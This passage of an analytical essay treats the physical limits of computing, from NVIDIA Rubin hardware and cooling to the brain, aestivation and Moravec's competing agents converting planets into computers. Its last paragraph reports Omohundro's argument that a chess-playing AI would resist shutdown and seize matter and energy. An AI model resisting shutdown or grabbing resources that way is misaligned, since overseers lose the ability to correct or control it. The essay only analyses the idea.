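The last column compares each operation with the erasure of a single bit, which is misleading. AI programs mostly multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, which NVIDIA counts as two operations. In principle, this step need not erase anything, because a machine that keeps both factors can subtract their product from the new total to recover the old one, apart from rounding error.

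An ordinary circuit does a multiply-and-add step with many gates, most of which discard information. If 300 gates each discard one bit, the Landauer limit for the whole step is 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that one Rubin GPU uses up to 2,300 watts. At that power and its peak rate of 1.75 × 10¹⁶ steps per second, the GPU uses 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ joules per step, about 150,000 times the limit.

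Counting transistors gives a smaller gap. The GPU has 336 billion of them and runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second, so it uses an average of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per cycle, which is 1,000 times the Landauer limit. This understates the gap, because most transistors don't switch in any given cycle. The figure of 150,000 seems the fairest of the three, although it depends on the guess of 300 gates.

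The energy per operation also depends on which equipment is counted, as Takahashi and Hayashi stress. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to a group of 16 racks with their networking, storage and cooling, and using that figure raises the energy per 4-bit operation from 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules.

### Speed and storage per kilogram

NVIDIA's specifications don't list a weight for the Vera Rubin rack, but HPE lists an earlier 72-GPU rack at about 3,300 pounds (1,500 kilograms). If the Vera Rubin rack weighs the same, it performs 1.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second per kilogram.

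The quantum limit for solid carbon is 5 × 10⁴⁰ changes of state per second per kilogram. If every transistor in the rack's GPUs changes state once per cycle, they make 3.8 × 10¹⁹ changes per second per kilogram, 21 orders of magnitude below that limit. The limit set by heat is much closer. The rack uses about 150 watts per kilogram, which at the Landauer limit would allow 5 × 10²² erasures per second per kilogram, only about 1,400 times the transistor figure.

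The rack also holds up to 75 terabytes of working memory, or 4 × 10¹¹ bits per kilogram. Storing one bit per atom would fit about 10¹⁴ times as much in the same mass.

GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* gives the cabinet's size as 1.2 by 0.6 by 2.3 metres, so the cabinet performs 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second per cubic metre. The main GPU chips take up less than 100 cubic centimetres, about one part in 17,000 of the volume. Memory, wiring, power supplies, pipes and empty space make up nearly all the rest.

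The previous design, the GB200 NVL72, weighs 1.36 tonnes and uses 120 kilowatts, according to TechRadar, and performs 7.2 × 10¹⁷ four-bit operations per second. The newer design performs about 3.2 times as many operations per second per kilogram. It performs 1.9 times as many operations per joule and uses 1.7 times as much power per kilogram, so nearly half of the improvement came from the increase in power.

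Much of the rest came from specialising further in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of the calculating units for those formats only. Speed on 16-bit numbers rose 1.6 times while the rack's power nearly doubled, so peak 16-bit operations per joule seem to have fallen slightly.

### What uses the energy

Ordinary switching loses ½CV² of energy each time a wire changes value, so halving the voltage would cut the loss to a quarter, but voltages have stopped falling. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) put supply voltages at 0.5 to 2 volts, and Rubin's circuit boards still feed the GPU at about 1 volt.

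Leakage limits how far designers can lower a chip's voltage. A transistor that is switched off blocks current with an energy barrier, but thermal motion still carries some electrons over it. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 60 millivolts so that the chip can switch at a lower voltage increases leakage tenfold.

Moving a number across a large chip takes more energy than doing arithmetic with it. A wire on a chip typically has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre, so at 1 volt it takes roughly 10⁻¹³ joules to change the value on one millimetre of wire. That is more than the GPU's total energy use per 4-bit operation. Sending a 4-bit number 26 millimetres, from one side of a large chip to the other, takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules if half the bits change, or 40 times the GPU's total energy use per multiply-and-add.

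GPUs therefore have to use each number many times before fetching another, and a program that needed new data at every step would leave almost all the calculating units idle. Rubin's main memory delivers 19.2 terabytes per second, which is one 4-bit number for every 450 or so multiply-and-add steps. If each bit takes 4 picojoules to fetch, which is typical of recent memory of this kind, memory traffic at full speed uses about 600 watts, a quarter of the GPU's power. Connections are slower over longer distances, at 3 terabytes per second to the other GPUs in the rack and 0.45 to the network outside.

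### Why engineers don't pack chips tighter

Transistors could be far smaller. Rubin's silicon consists mainly of two dies of about 8.6 square centimetres each, roughly the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. On average, each transistor takes up a square 70 nanometres wide, although the manufacturing process is called "3 nm". Markov puts the limit set by the spacing of atoms at about one device per nanometre in each direction. That would allow 5,000 times as many transistors on the same area, but the chip would melt if each still used as much energy as now.

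Even today's chips are hard to cool. If the two dies released all 2,300 watts, they would give off 134 watts per square centimetre, and a surface that could only radiate would have to be at about 2,200 kelvin to get rid of that much. The memory stacks beside them use part of the power, so the dies probably release nearer 100 watts per square centimetre. For a related chip, the Rubin CPX, SemiAnalysis did not think it feasible to go beyond about 1 watt per square millimetre (100 watts per square centimetre).

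Vera Rubin's trays have no fans. Liquid flows through metal plates pressed against the chips, and NVIDIA has narrowed the spacing of the plates' channels from 150 to 100 micrometres so that the liquid touches more metal. A layer of liquid metal carries heat from the chip's lid into the plate. Removing 227 kilowatts with water that warms by 10 degrees takes more than 5 litres a second. In space, a perfect radiator at 45°C, the temperature at which the rack's coolant arrives, would need about 390 square metres to shed that heat, 40 times the surface of the cabinet.

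Microfluidic cooling runs liquid through channels in the silicon itself, which removes the layers between the chip and the coolant. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University used it to remove 790 watts per square centimetre from a test chip, so 100 watts per square centimetre is not a physical limit. But etched channels weaken the chip, can clog, and take up space that designers might want for vertical wiring.

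Stacking chips shortens the wires but concentrates the heat in a smaller area. Two stacked Rubin dies would release twice as much heat per square centimetre as one, and heat from the die further from the coolant would have to pass through the other. Manufacturers already stack memory, which runs much cooler than logic, and each Rubin GPU has eight such stacks.

Chips need a supply of electricity as well as a way to remove heat. A 2,300-watt chip at 1 volt draws 2,300 amperes, and a path with a resistance of just 20 millionths of an ohm would waste over 100 watts. Engineers therefore keep the voltage high until the last few centimetres before the chip. Chu and colleagues calculate that supplying a board with 96 amperes at 50 volts loses 17 times less power in the conductors than supplying it with 400 amperes at 12 volts. Running chips at lower voltages to save energy makes these losses harder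 to avoid, since the same power at half the voltage needs twice the current.

Large chips are likely to contain defects. If defects fall at random with an average of D per square centimetre, a fraction e^(−DA) of chips with area A have none. At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 42 per cent of dies the size of Rubin's would have no defects, but if dies were paired without testing, only 18 per cent of pairs would have none. Makers therefore include spare parts and switch off the faulty ones. NVIDIA prints 91 processor cores on Vera, the rack's companion chip, and sells it with 88 switched on.

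Whole racks need spares too. In AMD's rival Helios rack, the network reroutes data when a link fails, which reduces bandwidth by about 3 per cent, or 17 per cent if one of its six switch trays fails. All these spares add mass that does no computing in normal use. Greater density also has to be worth the money, and an owner with cheap floor space can often do better by buying more machines than by buying denser ones.

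### What is left for ordinary transistors

When Markov wrote in 2014, chips had fewer than a billion logic gates and used at most about 100 watts. Transistors were shrinking faster than their power use, and Markov expected designers would soon have to keep 99 per cent of a chip switched off at any moment, a problem known as dark silicon. Designers have since filled chips with identical low-precision units and cooled them with liquid, so one package can now use 2,300 watts. The problem persists in a milder form, as SemiAnalysis reports that power limits keep GPUs well short of their peak speeds in practice. Clock speeds are still in the range Markov gave, 1 to 6 billion cycles per second.

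Estimates of how much further conventional transistors can improve depend heavily on their assumptions. Every row below except the second uses the same guess of 300 bits per multiply-and-add.

| Assumption | Joules per multiply-and-add | Improvement on a Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's estimate that ordinary logic will stall at 1,000 electronvolts per bit | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 times |
| Today's design at 0.2 volts, Markov's lower limit for supply voltage | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 25 times |
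| 65 kT per bit for reliability, with no losses in wires | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1,600 times |
| Landauer limit | 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 150,000 times |

The third row is out of reach for any design with long wires, and the fourth for any that uses ordinary switching. A range of 3 to 25 times seems more realistic. Even that is optimistic about the second row, since transistors at 0.2 volts switch far more slowly and an owner would need many more of them for the same speed. Some operators already trade speed for efficiency on a smaller scale. Rubin GPUs have an 1,800-watt setting with better performance per watt, and several large buyers ran earlier GPUs below full power for the same reason.

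If operations per joule keep rising 1.9 times per two-year generation, room for a 25-fold improvement would run out in about ten years. It could take longer, because part of the recent gain came from switching to 4-bit numbers, and little more can be gained by using fewer bits. Reversible chips could go further if their overheads turn out to be small. The price of computing can also keep falling after efficiency stalls. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for the last six decades.

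### The brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, so it uses a tenth as much power per kilogram as the rack. Estimates of how much computing it does differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because people count different things.

One way to estimate the brain's computing rate is to count signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells influence each other. If each passes on 0.1 to 10 signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a signal has arrived, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each cell's branches takes about 10²², according to a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

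Other estimates start from what the brain achieves. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job, scaled the result up to the whole brain and got about 10¹⁴ operations per second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary.

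| Assumed operations per second | Joules per operation | Operations per second per kilogram | Energy per operation compared with the rack's 4-bit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 22 times more |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 4.5 times less |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 4,500 times less |

Takahashi and Hayashi call the brain orders of magnitude more efficient than modern AI. On the middle estimate, the brain is less than ten times as efficient as the newest rack, and the rack is more than twice as fast per kilogram. Real programs seldom reach the rack's peak speed, so the brain's efficiency lead would be larger in practice. The brain has some clear physical advantages. Its nerve impulses swing by about 0.1 volts, compared with about 1 volt in chips, and its synapses both store and process information, so less data has to travel.

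At body temperature, the Landauer limit allows at most 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second on the brain's 20 watts. The brain therefore can't be performing 10²² irreversible operations a second, so the highest estimates, which reach that figure, must measure how hard a brain is to simulate on a different kind of machine.

### Is there a best arrangement of matter?

The physicist Suzanne Gildert bases her argument in *Why “Computronium” is really “Unobtanium”* on this difference between doing something and simulating it. A helium atom settles into its energy levels by itself, while a computer needs tens of grams of silicon to calculate them. In Gildert's view, matter is most efficient at what it does naturally, and making it compute anything else adds overhead. The overhead depends on the task, so no arrangement of matter can be best for everything.

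Gildert compares updating the pixels of a game with working out the hundredth term of a sequence in which each term depends on the one before. A thousand small processors suit the pixels, but 999 of them would sit idle on the sequence. Gildert argues that having matter rearrange itself for each job would not solve the problem, because rearranging would take time and effort and would require knowing in advance what the job needed. Turing's proof that one machine can run any program doesn't solve it either, because it doesn't show that the machine would run every program quickly.

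The conclusion that no single substance is best at everything looks right. Rubin, for example, is about 1,000 times faster on 4-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, partly because NVIDIA chose to devote its silicon to 4-bit arithmetic.

But the argument does not rule out agents getting close to the best arrangement for the work they have. Markov cites special-purpose chips that sped up molecular simulation 100-fold and made video decoding 500 times more efficient. A general-purpose machine can be that much less efficient, but a factor of 500 is small beside the factor of 150,000 between a Rubin GPU and the Landauer limit. Rearranging also takes little time relative to long jobs, since a machine that spends an hour reconfiguring itself for a month's work loses about 0.14 per cent of its time.

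Gildert's point is compatible with competition driving agents to maximise computation, but it implies that rivals would not converge on one uniform material. An agent that mostly searches for drug molecules and one that mostly forecasts storms would build different machines from the same kilogram of matter. An agent that guessed wrongly about its future work could lose to a rival whose hardware was cruder but better suited to the job.

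## Which resource runs out first, and does it pay to wait?

An agent needs matter to build computers, energy to run them and somewhere to send the heat. Around a star like the Sun, energy runs out long before matter does. The Sun emits 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts and the planets have a total mass of about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, which is 0.14 watts per kilogram. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack uses about 150 watts per kilogram. At that rate, 2.5 × 10²⁴ kilograms of racks would use all the Sun's power. That is about two-fifths of the mass of the Earth and a thousandth of the mass of the planets.

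Most of the planets' mass is hydrogen and helium, which would make poor chips. But the four rocky planets alone weigh 1.2 × 10²⁵ kilograms, and the Sun's entire output could supply them with only 32 watts per kilogram, about a fifth of what a rack uses per kilogram.

As hardware uses less energy per operation, matter becomes scarcer relative to energy. Racks like Rubin running on all the Sun's light would perform about 4 × 10³⁹ four-bit operations per second, while *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) puts the ceiling for computers at the Landauer limit near 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second. If a machine matched the rack's speed per kilogram on a thousandth of the power, the Sun could power computers made from the whole mass of the planets, and matter and energy would run out together. Ordinary transistors will probably improve by only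 3 to 25 times, so energy would remain scarcer than matter for them.

### Radiators need matter too

An agent can shed more heat by using more matter to build radiators. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett 2026) considers thin-film computers spread through the cold outer parts of a planetary system. The film weighs 5 grams per square metre, comparable to today's solar sails, and radiates from both faces. At that weight, the matter needed per watt is as follows.

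| Item | Kilograms per watt |
|---|---|
| All the planets, divided by the Sun's output | 7 |
| The four rocky planets, divided by the Sun's output | 0.03 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 0.007 |
| Film radiator at 300 K | 0.000005 |
| Film radiator at 30 K | 0.05 |
| Film radiator at 12 K | 2 |

At 300 kelvin the radiators weigh almost nothing compared with the computers. Radiator film for the Sun's whole output would weigh about 2 × 10²¹ kilograms, a little over twice the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. Erasing a bit takes less energy with a colder radiator, but the area needed to radiate a given power grows as 1/T⁴. Below about 50 kelvin the film outweighs the computers. At 12 kelvin, film for the Sun's whole output would weigh 8 × 10²⁶ kilograms, which is 0.4 of Jupiter's mass and about 70 times the mass of the rocky planets. Film can't be made from hydrogen or helium, so an agent that wanted to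 use all the sunlight would run out of solid matter if it cooled its radiators to around 35 kelvin.

Wright expects scarce mass to favour small, hot structures. Garrett replies that an agent using only a small fraction of a star's output has plenty of matter. Matching humanity's present power use at the distance where the temperature is 12 kelvin would take a film with a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. Sunlight there is only about 0.005 watts per square metre, but the film needed to radiate the heat is also large enough to collect the light. Garrett thinks nobody can settle in advance which constraint would limit a real civilisation. On these figures, it depends mainly on how much of the star's light the agent wants to use.

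### On a planet, heat comes first

Averaged over its surface, the Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and radiates the same amount to space. If something adds heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. From the σT⁴ law, with the Earth radiating at an average of 255 kelvin, each extra watt per square metre would raise the temperature by

255 / (4 × 240) ≈ 0.27 kelvin.

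Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the real figure is nearer 0.8 kelvin.

According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), the world used energy at an average rate of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts in 2025. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.037 watts of waste heat per square metre, enough for about 0.03 kelvin of warming. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap close to a hundred times as much heat. Waste heat would cause one kelvin of warming at about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, 34 times present use. The world would reach that level in about 180 years if energy use grew by 2 per cent a year.

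That much power would run about 2.8 billion Vera Rubin racks. Together they would weigh 4 billion tonnes, about as much as the cement the world makes in a year. The planet would therefore overheat when less than a trillionth of its mass had become computers.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the Earth's limited ability to absorb heat will be the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades, but they give no figure for the limit. Gurses estimates that data centres used 55 billion watts of electricity in 2025, or about 130 billion watts counting the energy that power stations use to supply it. That total would have to grow about 5,000-fold to warm the Earth by a kelvin, which would take 49 years if it doubled every four. Heat could therefore become the main bottleneck within decades, but only if growth stays very fast for half a century. Zhu and Zhu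 also warn that the climate could shift abruptly before the average warming looks serious.

They point out that the source of the energy matters, because fossil and nuclear fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, while solar and wind power redirect heat that the Earth was already receiving. A dark solar panel on pale sand does add some heat, because it absorbs light that the sand would have reflected. A small enough demand for energy would never come near the limit. Sandberg told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that solar panels over part of the Sahara could power quantum-dot hardware running all of humanity as software indefinitely.

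An agent that wants more can move its computers into space, where radiating a billion watts at 45°C takes about 1.7 square kilometres of surface. Zhu and Zhu add that each machine must first run long enough to offset the heat released by its launch. This seems a small obstacle. If a launch burns 500 megajoules of fuel per kilogram of cargo, which is plausible for a large rocket, a rack gives off as much heat in 39 days as its launch did. The added mass of its panels and radiators would lengthen this somewhat.

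### When idle matter is worth converting

Once an irreversible computer has all the devices its energy supply can run, extra matter is useful only for storage. A reversible computer can also use that matter to compute faster. As Earley showed, its total speed grows with the square root of the product of its power and its number of devices, so doubling either one raises speed by 41 per cent. An agent that buys both gets the most speed by spending half its budget on each, whatever their prices.

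Suppose an agent's reversible machines start with the same mass and power as the racks that use up the Sun's light. If the agent converts the rest of the planets into reversible machines too, it has about 1,050 times as many devices sharing the same power. Total output rises by the square root of 1,050, or about 32 times. As the fraction of matter made into computers approaches 1, operations per second per kilogram fall to about 1/32 of their starting value.

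Spreading power over more, slower devices stops helping once they run so slowly that leakage outweighs the energy saved. If a device is most efficient at a tenth of its starting speed, the agent can usefully spread its power over 100 times as many devices, and using more matter than that brings no gain.

### Matter as fuel

Matter can also supply energy. The table uses Gurses's figures for the fraction of a kilogram's rest energy, mc², that different processes release. The last column shows how long the kilogram's share of sunlight, 0.14 watts, would take to deliver the same energy.

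| Process | Share of rest energy released | Equivalent sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Burning hydrogen in oxygen | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.6 years |
| Splitting uranium-235 | 0.092% | 18 million years |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.71% | 140 million years |
| Spiralling into a black hole that does not spin | 5.7% | 1.1 billion years |
| Spiralling into a black hole that spins near the top speed | 32% | 6.4 billion years |

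The Sun will shine for about 5 billion more years, so fusing the planets would add at most 3 per cent to the energy available over that time. Fusion and building would also compete little for the same atoms, because hydrogen is the best fusion fuel and one of the worst building materials. Any kind of matter can fuel a black hole, however, and in the 80,000 Hours interview Sandberg describes a civilisation that feeds matter into the discs around black holes once the stars have burned out.

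An agent in that position has to divide its matter between fuel and hardware. Let it hold a fixed mass, burn a fraction x at a steady rate over a time t, and build reversible computers from the rest. By the square-root law, the total number of operations is proportional to

√(t × x × (1 − x)),

which is largest when x is one half. The agent should burn half its matter however efficient the reaction is. An irreversible computer at the Landauer limit needs so little hardware that its owner should burn nearly everything.

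The formula also gives a reason to compute slowly, because taking four times as long doubles the total computation even if the surroundings never get any colder.

### Thinking for ever on a finite supply

The surroundings get colder as the universe expands. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that has filled space since soon after the Big Bang, is now at 2.7 kelvin and still cooling. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could use this cooling to go on for ever.

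Dyson assumed that a creature copied into colder hardware would have the same experiences, but at a speed proportional to its temperature T. Its heat output would then fall as T², because the heat carried by each bit of entropy and the number of bits produced per second are both proportional to T. But the electrons in its radiator can shed heat at a rate proportional to at most T³, so below some temperature the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. Dyson proposed that the creature hibernate, waking for a smaller and smaller share of the time while its radiator keeps working as it sleeps.

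If the creature's temperature falls with time as t⁻ᵖ and the share of time it spends awake falls in proportion, its total experienced time is proportional to the integral of t⁻²ᵖ over all future time, and its total energy use is proportional to the integral of t⁻³ᵖ. Experienced time is infinite if p is at most 1/2, and energy use is finite if p is more than 1/3. Dyson chose p = 3/8, which meets both conditions. On his figures, a society as complex as present-day humanity could think forever on about as much energy as the Sun emits in eight hours.

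Astronomers then found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, pointed out that such a universe never cools to absolute zero, because its horizon, beyond which no signal can reach an observer, gives off radiation at a constant temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Every moment of experience therefore uses at least a fixed minimum of energy, so a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of moments.

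Krauss and Starkman argued that hibernation fails even without a temperature floor. The alarm clock that wakes the sleeper needs energy, and it will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. A finite machine also has a finite number of states, so it cannot keep erasing information and radiating heat forever. In Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson concluded that Krauss and Starkman were right if life is digital, but that life might still last forever if it is analog. Analog life would still face the temperature floor, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that the scenario fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Krauss and Starkman put the limits at 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years, so they are of more philosophical than practical interest.

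### The case for waiting

If total computation is finite, an agent might still want to make it as large as possible. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest sleeping until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through a hot season, and offer it as a reason why nobody has seen alien civilisations.

The argument for waiting depends on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy of kT ln 2 needed to erase a bit. In about 1.4 trillion years the microwave background will have cooled to the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and a joule will be able to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The energy in the Earth's mass alone would then allow more erasures than the energy in the whole observable universe would allow now.

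No agent could collect the full multiplier, because cold objects radiate heat too slowly. At 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 10¹⁷ years to radiate the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues calculate what happens if such a computer must use up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, in case protons decay. It would run on 5.7 × 10²¹ watts at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ kelvin and perform about 10⁹⁰ erasures. (The paper gives 10⁸⁰, which is inconsistent with its figures for power and temperature.) The multiplier over computing at today's background temperature would be about 360,000.

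They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic for an agent without a deadline. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. Below it, quantum tunnelling causes more memory errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. Waiting for 10⁻⁸ kelvin would let the agent do about 270 million times as much computation with the same energy, but the computer would have to last for more than 10⁴⁴ years.

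Even if physics favours waiting, agents that wait must also have solved their own coordination problems and be able to hold their territory against everyone else while dormant.

### Negentropy as the resource

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) dispute the thermodynamics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, arguing that erasure uses up negentropy rather than energy. Negentropy is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have with the same energy, and one bit of it erases one bit of memory at any temperature. Sandberg confirmed to them that they had summarised the original argument fairly.

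Their model distinguishes the heat bath, whose temperature nobody controls, from a reservoir, which is any limited store that the agent controls. Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion follows if the reservoir can supply work but cannot take in entropy. The entropy from erased bits must then go into the bath, so a colder bath is better. But real matter includes hot and cold bodies that have not yet reached the same temperature, and it can take in a great deal of entropy.

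Take two blocks, one at 400 kelvin and one at 100 kelvin, that each absorb 1,000 joules per kelvin of warming. (Real materials absorb less when very cold.) An ideal engine between them can power an eraser that puts the entropy of the erased bits into the colder block. When no difference is left, both blocks are at 250 kelvin, because no energy has gone anywhere else. Their entropy has risen by

1,000 × ln(250² / (400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin,

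and dividing by k ln 2 gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the calculation, so the agent gains nothing by putting this work off.

Now the blocks can only do more work against something colder. A block at temperature T_R that cools by a small amount gives up heat, and an ideal engine turns the fraction 1 − T/T_R of it into work, where T is the temperature of the bath. Adding this up until the block reaches T, and dividing by kT ln 2 per erasure, gives Bennett and colleagues' formula for the number of bits:

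N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)),

where C is the block's heat capacity. For the two blocks at 250 kelvin, the results are as follows.

| What the agent does with the blocks | Bits erased |
|---|---|
| Uses only the difference between them | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Then runs them against a bath at 3 K | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Or waits and runs them against a bath at 0.03 K | 1.7 × 10³⁰ |

At this stage, waiting is better by a factor of about 100. An agent that uses the 3-kelvin bath at once cannot catch up later by continuing to use the blocks as the bath cools, because each small drop in temperature, ΔT, adds only about ½(ΔT/T)² to the bracketed term in the formula. Ten equal-ratio steps from 3 kelvin to 0.03 kelvin would add less than 2 per cent to what the blocks have already yielded, and smaller steps would add even less.

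The early erasures barely reduce this bonus. If the agent had left the blocks at 400 and 100 kelvin and waited for the 0.03-kelvin bath, it would have erased 4.7 × 10²⁵ more bits at the end and the same number fewer at the start, so the total would not change. In this example, Bennett and colleagues are right that the agent need not sleep, and Sandberg and colleagues are right that nearly all the erasures come late.

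### When waiting pays

An agent should avoid sending heat into the open sky too early. Bennett and colleagues conclude that delaying erasures helps only once an agent controls all the matter within its reach, can keep that matter from leaking heat, and has brought it to equilibrium. The present universe is nowhere near that state.

Two complications favour acting now. Sandberg and colleagues treat error correction as the unavoidable use of negentropy, but Bennett and colleagues note that a computer driven by thermal motion also loses energy to friction, though less as it slows down. If errors build up at a steady rate, the computer has a best speed, and running slower wastes negentropy. Bennett and colleagues also doubt that the gain from waiting would hold in a realistic universe, where insulation is never perfect and the background absorbs heat ever more slowly as it thins.

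Stars also complicate waiting, because they keep burning while an agent is dormant. An agent that can only collect starlight loses any it doesn't use as it arrives. But Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only 0.07 per cent of its mass over its lifetime, so an agent able to take stars apart and feed them to black holes would lose little by waiting.

Later authors have mostly sided with the critics. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) records criticism of aestivation on thermodynamic and opportunity-cost grounds. Garrett cites Bennett and colleagues for the view that computing now need not use more energy than computing later. But Garrett's film radiates its heat into the open sky at around 12 kelvin, which is the one thing that forfeits the gain from waiting. Garrett's argument is stronger for starlight, which would escape if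 nobody used it.

*In physical eschatology is aestivation a sound strategy*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that nobody knows the fate of the universe well enough to plan around it, and that an AI may need the results of its computations early. Sandberg and colleagues had considered some other cosmic futures and thought waiting would still make sense in them. The second objection is harder to answer, because a design for a better machine, or for a defence against a rival, is worth much less if it is finished after the rival arrives.

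An agent may also find a cold place without waiting. Gurses notes that a large black hole is a cold sink, because heat that falls in adds entropy in proportion to one over the hole's temperature. A hole of a billion solar masses is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin. Again, though, the heat can only be shed slowly. A radiator at 0.01 kelvin that surrounded such a hole, with the rest of the sky screened off, could send roughly 4 × 10¹¹ watts into it. That is several times the electrical power that data centres used in 2025, and each erasure would need about a 270th of the minimum energy that the open sky now allows. But it is a tiny fraction of a star's output, so an agent would have to choose between a few erasures that each use very little energy and many that each use more.

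### Why inert matter is worth controlling

Matter at a single temperature with no fuel left has no negentropy of its own, but Bennett and colleagues found that it is still useful because an agent can use it to build a large insulated container around empty space. The background radiation trapped inside becomes a cold reservoir that the agent controls. Entropy put into this reservoir is not lost to the open sky, so the agent can later reverse the transfer. The agent can keep building containers for as long as it can find more matter for walls.

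The containers would have to be enormous. A box of trapped radiation starting at 2.7 kelvin must be about 12 kilometres wide to absorb one joule while its temperature doubles. Storing a star's worth of heat would take a vast number of these boxes.

This gives agents a reason to take control of as much of the universe as they can, including the dead parts, and it has little to do with computing. Bennett and colleagues note that it applies equally to an agent that wants to make a galaxy-sized work of art, since moving matter into place also uses up negentropy. An agent that followed this incentive would hold more and more mass, including insulating walls that don't compute, while the fraction of it that computes went down.

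## Why might competition push agents to convert matter into computers?

In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined organisations of intelligent robots competing as they spread through space. As they grow, a shrinking share of their territory borders unclaimed space, so success depends on making finer use of the matter they already hold. Moravec concluded that they would compute with a growing share of that matter until all activity became computation.

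### The shrinking frontier

Settlers who spread in every direction at a steady speed occupy a volume proportional to t³ after t years, so their territory grows by a fraction 3/t each year, whatever the speed. That is 3 per cent a year after a century and 0.03 per cent after 10,000 years. After year 300, an agent that improves its hardware by 1 per cent a year gains more from improvement than from expansion.

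Efficiency gains are also limited. A Rubin GPU uses about 150,000 times as much energy for each multiply-and-add as the Landauer limit, and hardware that improved by 1 per cent a year would close that gap in about 1,200 years. An agent that still wanted to grow would then have to use reversible computing or take resources from its rivals.

Moravec illustrated the potential gain by estimating storage capacity. He allowed 10¹⁸ bits for a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings, and assumed that every hundred atoms could store one bit. On those figures, the solar system could hold 10³⁰ cities of a million people each. However, nearly all of its atoms are in the Sun, and energy would run short long before storage did. At the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin, the Sun's output could power about 1.3 × 10¹¹ bit erasures a second for each of those 10³⁶ people. If a mind needs 10¹⁵ operations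 a second to think at our speed, and each operation erases a bit, they would think nearly 8,000 times more slowly than we do.

Moravec did not set the argument out in steps, but it needs at least five premises:

1. Agents differ in how much they compute, and they pass this trait on to their copies or successors.
2. Matter and energy are limited, and agents compete for them.
3. Agents that compute more grow faster.
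4. Denser computing gives an agent more computing from what it holds.
5. Nothing stops the race before it reaches the physical limits.

If all five premises hold, the claim about competition follows. The third and fifth need their own evidence, because something other than computing might drive growth and agents might find a way to stop competing.

The fourth premise can fail for an agent with plenty of matter and little energy, like the owner of the one-kilogram machine run at two speeds. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, describes a mechanical processor designed by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology. It would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide and perform a billion floating-point operations a second on 60 billionths of a watt. A kilowatt would run about 17 billion of these processors, which would fill one cubic millimetre. Each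 square millimetre of that cube's surface would then have to shed about 170 watts. Spread through a cube 13 millimetres wide, the same processors would do just as much computing and release about 1 watt per square millimetre, which is roughly what today's best liquid cooling can handle. (Omohundro allowed for this and imagined a machine the size of a sugar cube.)

### When computing serves almost any goal

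Agents might convert matter simply because computing is useful to them. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their builders deliberately counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more games, and a reason to gather space, time, free energy and matter, because these would help it play better.

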